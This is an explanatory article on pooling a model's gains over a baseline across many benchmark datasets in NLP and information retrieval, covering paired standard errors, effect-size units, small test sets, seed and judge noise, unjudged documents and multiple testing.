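# Meta-analysis of benchmark results: pooling a model's gains over a baseline across many datasets in NLP and information retrieval

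## What it means to pool gains over a baseline

Meta-analysis is a set of statistical methods for combining the results of several studies into one estimate. It is most common in medicine and psychology, where many teams run similar experiments on different samples of people and get different results. In natural language processing (NLP), which builds programs that handle human language, and in information retrieval, the study of search, datasets take the place of studies. Researchers run a new model and an older one on ten or twenty datasets and get a difference in score for each. Pooling combines these differences into one estimate of how much better the new model is, and also measures how uncertain that estimate is and how much the improvement varies across datasets.

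### The parts of a comparison

A dataset is a set of test items with their right answers. In question answering, an item is a question, and a model may score 1 or 0 on it. In retrieval, a dataset is called a test collection and consists of documents, queries and relevance judgments, which record the documents that human assessors found relevant to each query. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) describe the test collection as a laboratory tool for comparing retrieval approaches and trace it to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s.

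An item score is the score of one model on one item. For a query, a common choice is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It credits the model for each relevant document in its top ten, gives less credit further down the list, and divides the total by what a perfect ranking would have earned:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} rel_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

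Here $rel_i$ is the assessors' grade for the document at rank $i$. If a query has a single relevant document and the model ranks it third, the score is $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$. (The "gain" in the metric's name has nothing to do with a gain over a baseline.)

The treatment is the model or change under test, such as a new architecture or an old model with extra training data. The baseline, or control, is the model researchers compare it with. The gain is the treatment's mean item score minus the baseline's on the same dataset.

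Gains are measured on many datasets because people use language tools on text unlike the text that developers tested them on. Søgaard (2013), in *Estimating effect size across datasets*, gives the example of a parser that some users apply to novels and others to social media. A significance test on one dataset doesn't help them, because it covers only what would happen with more items sampled in the same way. Even a very large sample from one dataset may not show which model is better on another. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, compared language models on XQuAD, a question-answering benchmark in several languages. The gap between two of the models, Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, was 20.4 points in Hindi and 6.4 points in the opposite direction in German, with an uncertainty of less than 1.5 points on either figure.

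### Why raw scores are hard to compare across collections

*BEIR* (Thakur et al., 2021), the best-known suite of retrieval datasets, brought together 18 datasets, from COVID-19 papers to duplicate questions on Quora, and scored ten models on each by nDCG@10. BM25, an old and robust keyword-matching method, scored 0.789 on Quora and 0.158 on SCIDOCS, where the task is to predict which papers a scientific article cites. The method was the same on both, so the fivefold difference comes from the datasets.

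Datasets differ in difficulty and in how many relevant documents each query has. TREC-COVID, the COVID-19 collection, averages 493.5 relevant documents per query, so a model can fill its top ten with any of several hundred. ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counterarguments, has one per query, so the score depends on where the model ranks that document.

The judgments differ as well. Nobody can read five million documents for every query, so the builders of a collection usually gather the top results of several search systems, have assessors judge those, and treat everything else as irrelevant. Retrieval researchers also call this practice "pooling". Below, "judgment pool" means the set of documents that assessors saw, and "pooling" alone means combining gains. The number of judgments varies widely between datasets. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023)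 reports 66,336 judgments for the 50 queries of TREC-COVID and 339 for the 300 queries of SciFact, a fact-checking dataset.

Scores from two different TREC collections cannot validly be compared, according to Voorhees in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a lecture from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the TREC retrieval evaluations. By this rule, even a subset of a collection counts as a different collection. Some current work follows the rule, such as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which tests on 11 to 21 queries per domain, lists the published full-set BEIR scores for reference, and warns that the absolute values are not directly comparable.

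Averages over a suite are even harder to interpret. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports a reranker (a model that reorders another system's results) with 0.858 on TREC-COVID, 0.233 on SCIDOCS and a mean of 0.544 over seven collections. Such a mean still orders models that have run on the same datasets, but its size is almost impossible to interpret. *Ranger* (Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter, 2023) goes slightly too far in holding that a mean nDCG over different test sets has no meaning at all. The mean can also hide large differences on individual datasets. In the results of Kamalloo and colleagues, BM25 averages 0.429 over BEIR and uniCOIL, a neural model that learns weights for words, averages 0.428. Yet uniCOIL scores higher on nine of the 18 datasets and lower on the rest, with differences ranging from 0.096 ahead on Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, to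 0.127 behind on Quora.

### What subtracting the baseline removes

Gains are easier to compare across datasets than raw scores because subtracting the baseline's score removes the difficulty that both models share. Suppose the baseline's mean score on dataset $i$ is $a_i + b$, where $a_i$ is the effect of whatever makes the dataset easy or hard for both models and $b$ is the baseline's general ability. If the treatment scores $a_i + b + g_i$, the difference is the gain $g_i$. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Simple aggregate rankings of these models mix up an algorithm's capability with the difficulty of its datasets, so the paper uses a regression with a separate term for each dataset, which in effect estimates the $a_i$ instead of cancelling them.

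Older evidence suggests that comparisons between systems can remain stable when absolute scores change. Voorhees describes an experiment with three independent sets of judgments for 48 queries from TREC-4. Absolute scores changed with the assessor, but the ranking of the systems stayed much the same whichever combination of judgments the experimenters used.

But the cancellation depends on $a_i$ being the same for both models, and unjudged documents can make it differ. Thakur and colleagues checked the top ten results of several models on TREC-COVID and found that assessors had never seen 6.4% of BM25's results, against 14.4% for ANCE, a dense retriever (a model that matches queries and documents as vectors, so it can find documents that share no words with the query). All of those results had counted as wrong. After the team judged 980 more query–document pairs, BM25's score rose from 0.656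 to 0.668 and ANCE's from 0.654 to 0.735, so ANCE's gain over BM25 went from −0.002 to 0.067. An earlier study by Justin Zobel, which Voorhees cites, had found no bias in TREC collections against systems that contributed nothing to the judgment pool, but that finding evidently does not extend to every newer kind of model.

Gains are also hard to compare because the baseline leaves more room for improvement on some datasets than on others. BM25 falls 0.211 short of a perfect score on Quora and 0.842 short on SCIDOCS, so a gain of 0.05 closes about 24% of the gap on Quora and 6% on SCIDOCS. Whether these count as the same gain depends on whether gains are measured in absolute points or as a share of the gap. Work on pooling usually rescales the gains, if it rescales anything. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Score standardization for inter-collection comparison of retrieval systems*, instead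 rescaled the scores themselves, so that a system's result depends much less on the collection.

### Three questions that one table can answer

Readers may have any of three questions about a table of results, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Kamalloo and colleagues' figures for SPLADE, a neural model that adds related terms to queries and documents, show how the questions differ.

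*Is the treatment better on this dataset?* On Natural Questions, SPLADE scores 0.544 and BM25 scores 0.329, a gain of 0.215. On Touché-2020, where the task is to find arguments, SPLADE scores 0.124 lower than BM25. Each result applies only to its own dataset and is uncertain because the number of queries is limited.

One way to pool gains is to count the datasets on which the model beats the baseline. Judging by raw scores alone, SPLADE does so on 15 of 18. Some of those wins may be luck, and the expected number of lucky wins grows with the number of datasets. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) handles this with a partial conjunction test, which tests the claim that the model is better on at least *u* of *N* datasets. A count doesn't measure the size of the gains, so SPLADE's lead of 0.001 on SCIDOCS counts as much as its lead of 0.215 on Natural Questions.

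The average gain over the 18 datasets is 0.045, and Natural Questions alone supplies about a quarter of that. Calling this the average gain on "datasets of this kind" turns a description of those 18 into a claim about others that nobody has tested yet, which is usually what a user cares about.

Sälevä and colleagues find all three styles in multilingual NLP: separate conclusions for each language, counts such as 13 out of 43 language pairs, and single leaderboard averages.

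SPLADE's mean gain of 0.045 is exactly the difference between 0.474 and 0.429, two of the mean scores that were hard to interpret, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the averages. A plain mean of gains therefore provides no information that a leaderboard lacks. Meta-analysis adds an error on the estimate and a measure of how much the gains differ, and uses these to derive a weight for each dataset.

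Meta-analysis came late to NLP and information retrieval. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) observed that machine learning had almost entirely ignored statistical tests for comparing several algorithms over many datasets, and recommended some. Søgaard (2013) pointed out that the common rank-based tests do not estimate the size of the gain. He applied meta-analysis to NLP and compared its predictions of future gains with those of plain averages. Soboroff (2018) proposed meta-analysis for retrieval in *Meta-Analysis for Retrieval Experiments Involving Multiple Test Collections*. Ranger, a 2023 toolkit by Sertkan and colleagues, follows Soboroff's approach and performs the calculation for both fields.

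### Who ran the experiments

In designed pooling, one team runs both models on every dataset and keeps the score for each item. Tateno (2026) produced suitable data in *HAKARI-Bench* by running 55 models on 551 small retrieval tasks under the same conditions and storing each model's top 100 results for every query. With those records, anyone can compare two models query by query, compute the spread of the differences, or switch to another metric later.

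In retrospective pooling, an analyst collects gains from other people's papers or leaderboards. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) does this for the automatic scoring of students' short answers. The studies it draws on use different datasets and annotation procedures, and many report several models, so their results are not independent. Retrospective analysts usually lack item scores, which would give them the most direct way to find out how precise each gain is.

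Much everyday practice combines a team's own runs with published scores. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026), which introduces a new retrieval model, reports the team's own runs for that model and takes every competitor's scores from the public results repository of MTEB, a large benchmark for text-embedding models. The repository holds complete BEIR results for 156 models. Using it is convenient and probably more reliable than copying scores from papers, but comparing summary scores is still retrospective.

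### What to settle before computing anything

The baseline has to be a particular program with particular settings, because systems with the same name can score differently. On ArguAna, Thakur and colleagues report 0.315 for BM25, while Kamalloo and colleagues report 0.414. TAS-B, a dense retriever, scores nearly the same in both papers (0.429 and 0.436), so its gain over BM25 is 0.114 in the first and 0.022 in the second.

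The metric also needs to be chosen in advance, or researchers can try several and keep the one that gives the most favorable result. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) commits beforehand to one metric, one embedding model and no reranker for its main tests, expressly to prevent "metric shopping", and labels everything else exploratory.

The average gain also depends on which datasets are included. Without Natural Questions, SPLADE's average gain over BM25 falls from 0.045 to 0.035. Kamalloo and colleagues complain that papers often report results on partly overlapping subsets of BEIR. Averages over different subsets are not directly comparable.

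The population that the datasets represent is the hardest part to define. The statistics treat the datasets as a sample from some population, perhaps English retrieval tasks with short queries, or legal search in European languages. The datasets in BEIR were chosen for variety and from popular tasks that existing methods had not yet solved, rather than drawn at random. The queries within each dataset raise the same problem. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) points out that the distribution of queries a deployed system will face is often ill-defined, which makes the mean score an unstable target. An analyst who cannot name the population can still describe the datasets at hand, but has no basis for a claim about a new dataset.

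### A running example

Later sections reuse this invented example. A team has run a treatment and a baseline on five test collections, with nDCG@10 as the item score.

| Dataset | Items (queries) | Gain in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.060 |
| B | 200 | 0.030 |
| C | 400 | 0.010 |
| D | 100 | −0.020 |
| E | 1000 | 0.050 |

In every dataset, each model's item scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the per-item differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 0.20. The differences vary less because both models tend to do badly on the same hard queries.

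The treatment is ahead on four datasets of five. For the average gain there are two traditional answers. The macro-average gives each dataset the same weight:

$$\frac{0.060 + 0.030 + 0.010 - 0.020 + 0.050}{5} = 0.026$$

The micro-average gives each item the same weight, as if all 1,750 queries formed one big dataset:

$$\frac{50(0.060) + 200(0.030) + 400(0.010) + 100(-0.020) + 1000(0.050)}{1750} = \frac{61}{1750} \approx 0.035$$

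The micro-average is higher because dataset E holds 57% of the queries and has a large gain. BEIR is similarly imbalanced. Two collections of duplicate questions, Quora and CQADupStack, hold about 49% of all test queries, and TREC-COVID holds about 0.1%. This imbalance is a good reason to report the macro-average, as is customary for BEIR and related benchmarks. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) averages over the queries within each task, then takes the unweighted mean over the 13 tasks. The labels are not uniform, however. Tateno uses "micro" for an average that weights every task equally and "macro" for one that weights every benchmark (a group of tasks) equally. On a scale of 100, BM25 has a micro-average of 47.6 and a macro-average of 50.2 under these definitions.

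Both averages are legitimate. The macro-average describes the gain on a typical dataset, and the micro-average describes the gain on a typical query among those pooled. But the macro-average gives dataset A, with 50 queries, the same weight as dataset E, with 1,000, although a mean over 50 queries is far noisier. The micro-average weights datasets by size, so one large dataset can determine most of the result even if its true gain differs from the true gain on every other dataset.

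## Measuring the gain within one dataset

A gain measured over 50 queries is an estimate, and another 50 queries of the same kind would have given a different one. The macro-average and the micro-average ignore this uncertainty and treat each dataset's gain as a known number. To account for it, pooling needs an effect size and its variance from each dataset. The effect size is the gain in some chosen unit, and the variance is the square of its standard error. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate tends to fall from the gain that an unlimited supply of similar items would show.

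This assumes that the claim is about similar items in general. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a clear difference between two models on a benchmark may not be clear for the population. Researchers who pool results nearly always want to estimate the gain for the population, since few people are interested only in the particular queries tested.

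### The paired standard error

Both models run on the same items, so an analyst can subtract one score from the other item by item. The gain $D$ is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items:

$$SE(D) = \frac{s_{\text{diff}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An analyst who has only the two models' separate standard deviations, $s_1$ and $s_2$, needs one more number. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation $r$ times the two standard deviations:

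$$s_{\text{diff}}^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. In the running example both standard deviations are 0.30 and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.20, so $0.04 = 0.18 - 0.18r$ and $r$ is about 0.78. Treating the two runs as independent samples drops the last term, which raises the standard deviation of the difference to $\sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$ and makes every standard error 2.1 times too large.

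| Dataset | Gain | Paired standard error | 95% interval | Standard error without pairing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.005 to 0.115 | 0.060 | −0.058 to 0.178 |
| B | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.002 to 0.058 | 0.030 | −0.029 to 0.089 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 to 0.030 | 0.021 | −0.032 to 0.052 |
| D | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.059 to 0.019 | 0.042 | −0.103 to 0.063 |
| E | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.038 to 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.024 to 0.076 |

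The intervals for A, B and E exclude zero with pairing, but only E's does without it. Independent samples would need 4.5 times as many queries for each model to give the same precision.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended paired differences for comparing language models and explained why they help. A model's score on a question is its expected score on that question plus a random part that depends on which answer it gives. The random parts of two models' scores are unrelated, so pairing helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. Miller's worked example, which assumes two models with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, contains an error. The paper states that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12, a reduction of a half instead of a third. Correcting this lowers the paper's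 estimate of the number of questions a benchmark needs to detect a 3-point gain four times out of five from about 969 to about 727.

Published tables almost never report $r$. For benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a substitute. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the difference was usually close to the variance of one model's scores, which is $p(1-p)$ for a model with accuracy $p$. If both models' scores have the same variance, this implies a correlation near 0.5. An analyst who has only an accuracy and the number of questions $n$ can then use $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ as a rough standard error of the gain. Wang's data all come from right-or-wrong scoring, so applying the rule to nDCG would be a guess.

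An analyst can easily lose the pairing by accident, because software packages use the same label for different designs. In metafor, a widely used R package for meta-analysis, the manual page *Calculate Effect Sizes and Outcome Measures* (R Documentation) lists "MD" as the raw difference between independent groups. It lists "MC", for mean change, as the difference between paired measurements, which requires the correlation. An analyst who has only $s_{\text{diff}}$ can still use "MC" by entering $s_{\text{diff}}$ as the first standard deviation and setting the second standard deviation and the correlation to zero. In the Ranger toolkit of Sertkan and colleagues, however, "MD" means the paired difference. Someone who moves from Ranger to metafor and keeps the label will get the inflated errors in the right half of the table.

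### Choosing the unit

The raw difference $D$, with variance $s_{\text{diff}}^2/n$, is the easiest effect size to interpret because it stays on the metric's own scale. It suits datasets that all use the same metric, provided that a one-point difference means about the same thing on each. It can't be used to pool nDCG with accuracy, and it doesn't account for how much room for improvement the baseline left.

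To compare other units, suppose that the baseline averages 0.40 on dataset A and the treatment 0.46.

The standardized mean difference divides the gain by the spread of the item scores, which removes the metric's unit. Sertkan and colleagues give the version for pairs:

$$d = \frac{D}{s_{\text{within}}}, \qquad s_{\text{within}} = \frac{s_{\text{diff}}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}, \qquad V_d = \left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{2n}\right) 2(1-r)$$

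Small samples make $d$ slightly too large on average. Hedges' correction multiplies $d$ by $J = 1 - 3/(4(n-1)-1)$ to give Hedges' $g$, and multiplies the variance by $J^2$. On dataset A, $d$ is 0.200 and $g$ is 0.197. With a few hundred items the correction is negligible.

Standardizing is useful when the metrics differ, but it hides the practical size of a gain. A gain of 0.05 becomes 0.5 on a dataset where item scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, but 0.125 on one where the standard deviation is 0.40, even though users would notice the same improvement on both. The result also depends on which standard deviation is used as the divisor. The "SMCC" measure in metafor divides by the standard deviation of the differences, which turns dataset A's gain into 0.30 before any correction. Under that definition, a small change to a model can appear to have a huge effect simply because the old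 and new versions agree on nearly every item.

Papers that report a "15% relative improvement" are using a ratio of means. For pooling, analysts take its logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from zero. A small error in a mean $M$ changes $\ln M$ by about that error divided by $M$, which gives the variance:

$$L = \ln\frac{M_1}{M_2}, \qquad V_L \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_1^2}{M_1^2} + \frac{s_2^2}{M_2^2} - \frac{2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{M_1 M_2}\right)$$

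The ratio of the model's mean score to the baseline's makes sense as a unit if improvements tend to be proportional to the starting score. Both means must be positive, and a weak baseline inflates the ratio. For example, a model that raises the score from 0.02 to 0.06 has tripled it but is still nearly useless.

Relative error reduction is the share of the baseline's shortfall from a perfect score that the treatment removes, $(M_1 - M_2)/(1 - M_2)$, or 10% on dataset A. It equals one minus the ratio of the two errors, so an analyst can pool $\ln\frac{1-M_1}{1-M_2}$ using the variance formula above, with $1-M$ in place of each $M$. It suits benchmarks where the last few points are the hardest to gain, but it is less reliable when the baseline is strong. Moving from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the errors, but on a test of 200 questions it means one more right answer. Wrong labels add to this problem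 because they leave errors that no model can remove.

Within one dataset, these units lead to almost the same conclusion. The last row is negative because fewer errors are better:

| Effect size, dataset A | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.060 | 0.028 | 2.12 |
| Hedges' *g* | 0.197 | 0.094 | 2.10 |
| Log ratio of means | 0.140 | 0.067 | 2.07 |
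| Log ratio of errors | −0.105 | 0.050 | −2.09 |

Different units of gain can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. Measured as error reduction, a gain of 0.05 over BM25 is about four times as large on Quora as on SCIDOCS, but as a ratio of means it is a 32% improvement on SCIDOCS and only 6% on Quora. An analyst who picks the unit after seeing the results can therefore choose which datasets look impressive. The raw difference is the sensible default when all the datasets use the same metric, with one other unit as a check.

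For right-or-wrong scores there is also the odds ratio, the treatment's odds of a right answer divided by the baseline's. It handles both ends of the scale symmetrically: going from 50% to 60% and going from 90% to 93.1% both multiply the odds by 1.5. With $q = 1-p$, its logarithm has the variance

$$V \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_1 q_1} + \frac{1}{p_2 q_2} - \frac{2r}{\sqrt{p_1 q_1 p_2 q_2}}\right)$$

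Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 110, only the treatment is right on 30, only the baseline on 20, and neither on 40. The accuracies are 70% and 65%, which give an odds ratio of 1.26. Its logarithm is 0.23, with a standard error of 0.16. A different odds ratio uses only the 50 questions on which the models disagree. It is 30/20 = 1.5, and the variance of its logarithm is 1/30 + 1/20. In metafor, the version based on overall accuracies is "MPOR" and the one based on disagreements is "MPORC". They measure different things, so a meta-analysis should use the same one throughout. Both are hard to explain to readers, who tend to think an odds ratio of 1.5 means 50% more right answers. Neither can be used when one of its counts is zero, unless the analyst adds a small constant.

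Some tasks have no item scores at all. In GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks, two use a correlation between the model's outputs and the right answers as their official metric, and Sertkan and colleagues left both out of their GLUE analysis for that reason. Fisher's transformation makes such a correlation $\rho$ easier to pool:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad V_z = \frac{1}{n-3}$$

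But this is one model's score on a new scale, so pooling it over tasks gives the model's average performance without comparing it with a baseline. The gain is the difference between the two models' transformed scores. Correlations of 0.88 and 0.85 on 1,000 items differ by 0.12 after the transformation, and adding the two variances gives a standard error of 0.045. That is probably too large, because both models ran on the same items. A bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly drawing items at random with replacement, recomputing both correlations on each draw, and taking the standard deviation of their difference.

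### Standardizing scores against reference systems

Retrieval researchers had an earlier route to a common scale. The score standardization of Webber, Moffat and Zobel works one query at a time. For each query, it takes the mean $m_q$ and standard deviation $s_q$ of the scores that a set of reference systems achieved, such as the systems submitted to a TREC evaluation. A new system's score $x_q$ becomes

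$$x'_q = \frac{x_q - m_q}{s_q}$$

The method then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the cumulative normal distribution, which stops one extreme query from dominating the mean. A score of 0.5 means the system matched the reference systems' average on that query, whether the query was easy or hard.

Subtracting the baseline's score cancels the query's mean, so before the final mapping the method divides each difference by $s_q$. A difference of 0.10 becomes 2.0 on a query where the reference systems' scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.4 where the standard deviation was 0.25. This gives more weight to queries on which the reference systems had similar scores.

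The method needs scores from many systems on every query, whereas the effect sizes above need only the two models being compared. Its results also depend on which systems are used. If all the reference systems are keyword matchers that fail on a query, $s_q$ is close to zero and any model that succeeds gets a very large score before the mapping. Standardized scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference set. TREC collections come with a natural reference set, and Tateno's stored runs of 55 models could serve as another, but many datasets have none.

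### Small test sets

The 95% intervals so far use the normal approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the approximation by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 artificial test sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

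The normal interval fails most visibly at extreme scores. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula that performed well in the simulations, runs from 84% to 100%. The estimated variance of a gain is also zero if two models agree on every item of a small dataset, and a meta-analysis that weights datasets by precision would give that dataset unlimited weight.

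For paired comparisons on small datasets, every non-Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues tried fell well short of its stated coverage. They recommend a Bayesian method that draws 10,000 combinations of the two models' accuracies and a correlation, weights each combination by how well it fits the observed answers, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the weighted gains.

This problem seems smaller for retrieval scores. Urbano, De Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, fitted statistical models to the scores of real TREC systems and used them to generate scores on new queries, with known true means. Over more than 500 million simulated tests of several kinds, the paired t-test kept its false-alarm rate at the chosen level with 25, 50 and 100 queries. The t-test replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier that depends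 on the number of items. With 50 queries the multiplier is 2.01, and dataset A's interval widens only to 0.003 to 0.117. Urbano and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Bowyer and colleagues, who simulated right-or-wrong answers, often from models close to 0% or 100%, where the bell curve fits worst.

A correct interval on a short test may still be too wide to be useful. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied micro-benchmarks, which are small subsets chosen to stand in for a full benchmark. Using stored results from several hundred models, they found the smallest accuracy gap at which a subset puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With 10 random questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap was 20 points. One method of non-random selection reduced it to 12.5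 points, and the best method they tried reduced it to about 3. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the best method's gap was 6 points according to the results section (the abstract gives 4). With 250 questions, the gap was 2 points or less on the larger benchmarks, and random selection did about as well as the other methods.

A resolution of two points means getting the order right four times out of five, which is a much weaker standard than showing that a gain is real. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gain between two models near 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 points on 250 questions. For an 80% chance that the confidence interval excludes zero, the true gain must be 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points. Many published gains are smaller than that, which is one reason to pool them.

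### Noise that the item scores miss

The standard deviation of the item differences captures anything that varies independently from item to item, but not noise that shifts many items together. Testing more items doesn't reduce this shared noise.

A language model usually samples its output, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. With one answer per question, the standard error computed from the item scores already captures this variation. Averaging several answers per question reduces it. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's mean score by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can't exceed two-thirds however many answers are averaged. The analyst must average the answers to each question before computing the standard error, or the same question will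 count as several independent ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired test, by 8 in a paired test, and by only 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages many answers per question.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the outputs are, to reduce answer noise. In one of the paper's examples, the model's chance of being right on a true-or-false question is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance is rounded to 0 or 1. This removes the answer noise but triples the question noise, the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Wang saw this in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and answer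 noise at 0.8, with a similar total at both.

Some evaluations make the opposite mistake and report only the spread between repeated runs on the same questions. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and the first gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the second gets 52. The spread between runs is zero, but a different sample of 100 questions could easily change either score by 5, so the lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

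Training seeds are a more serious omission. A seed sets the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, and it affects every item at once. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On Natural Questions, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance in the choice of questions would produce, and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fewer did. A small item-level standard error can therefore show that one trained network beats another without showing that the training method is better. If an experimenter trains each model with $k$ seeds and the true mean score varies between seeds with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the variance of the gain is approximately

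$$V(D) \approx \frac{s_{\text{diff}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{k}$$

where $s_{\text{diff}}$ comes from item scores averaged over the seeds. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.008 for both models in the running example. With one seed each, dataset E's standard error doubles from 0.006 to 0.013, while dataset A's barely changes, from 0.028 to 0.030. Ignoring seeds thus makes large datasets look far more precise relative to small ones than they are.

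The wording of the prompt also affects every item. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU varied between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. When another language model grades the answers, the choice of judge can matter more. It was the largest source of variance in Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes to it more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, in the default setup. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% and 70% too small. Adding items made the usual intervals less reliable, because they shrank around a value that the choice of prompt or judge had shifted.

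These figures describe scores, and gains are less affected. A judge who is equally generous to both models adds the same amount to each score, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. Effects that favor one model remain, such as a prompt format that only one of them handles well, or the bias of language-model judges toward their own outputs, which *MARO* (2026) lists as a known fault of such judges. An experimenter can measure these effects by computing the gain separately under several prompts or judges and seeing how much it varies.

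Clustered questions are related because they share something, such as a reading passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably miss several of them. Miller's remedy adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{i} - D)\Big)^2}$$

In Miller's results for single models, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, but only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. The ratio may be smaller for a gain, because the effects of passages that are hard for both models partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The clustered formula also needs a reasonable number of clusters.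 In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals also fell short of their stated coverage on small test sets.

### Unjudged documents

The random errors discussed so far make a gain uncertain in both directions. Unjudged documents in a retrieval collection usually bias the gain against the model that returns more of them. Extra judgments on TREC-COVID raised ANCE's gain over BM25 by 0.069. This is almost two and a half times the standard error of dataset A in the running example, which has 50 queries, as TREC-COVID does. No interval based on the original item scores would have revealed this bias.

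The share of judged documents helps show how reliable a comparison between two retrieval models is. In their plots, Sertkan and colleagues print J@10, the percentage of the top ten results that assessors had judged, for both models next to each retrieval dataset. They treat a large difference between the models as a sign that the comparison is less reliable. The share also limits how far the measured gain can be from the true one. This limit is simplest to calculate for precision at 10, the fraction of the top ten that is relevant. If all of ANCE's unjudged results on TREC-COVID (14.4% of its top ten) were relevant and none of BM25's were, ANCE's true gain in precision over BM25 would be 0.144 higher than the measured one. If instead all of BM25's unjudged results (6.4%) were relevant and none of ANCE's were, the true gain would be 0.064 lower.

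Judging the missing documents is the best remedy where someone can pay for it. Another option is to delete unjudged documents from both rankings before scoring. This moves the documents below them up, so it rewards a model whose unjudged results were in fact irrelevant. Computing the gain with and without the unjudged documents at least shows how much it depends on the missing judgments. Pooling gains across more collections makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that the collections share. For example, if keyword systems supplied most of the judged documents in every collection, a dense retriever will tend to score too low on all of them.

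## Testing each dataset and counting the wins

Most papers summarize a table of gains by testing each dataset separately and counting the significant wins. The null hypothesis for each test is that the model has no true gain over the baseline on that dataset. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually count a win when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

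The 5% limit applies to each test separately. If the treatment has no true gain on any of $N$ independent datasets, the probability of at least one false win is $1 - 0.95^N$. That is 0.23 for five datasets, 0.60 for 18 and 0.994 for 100. Testing 100 such datasets produces five false wins on average.

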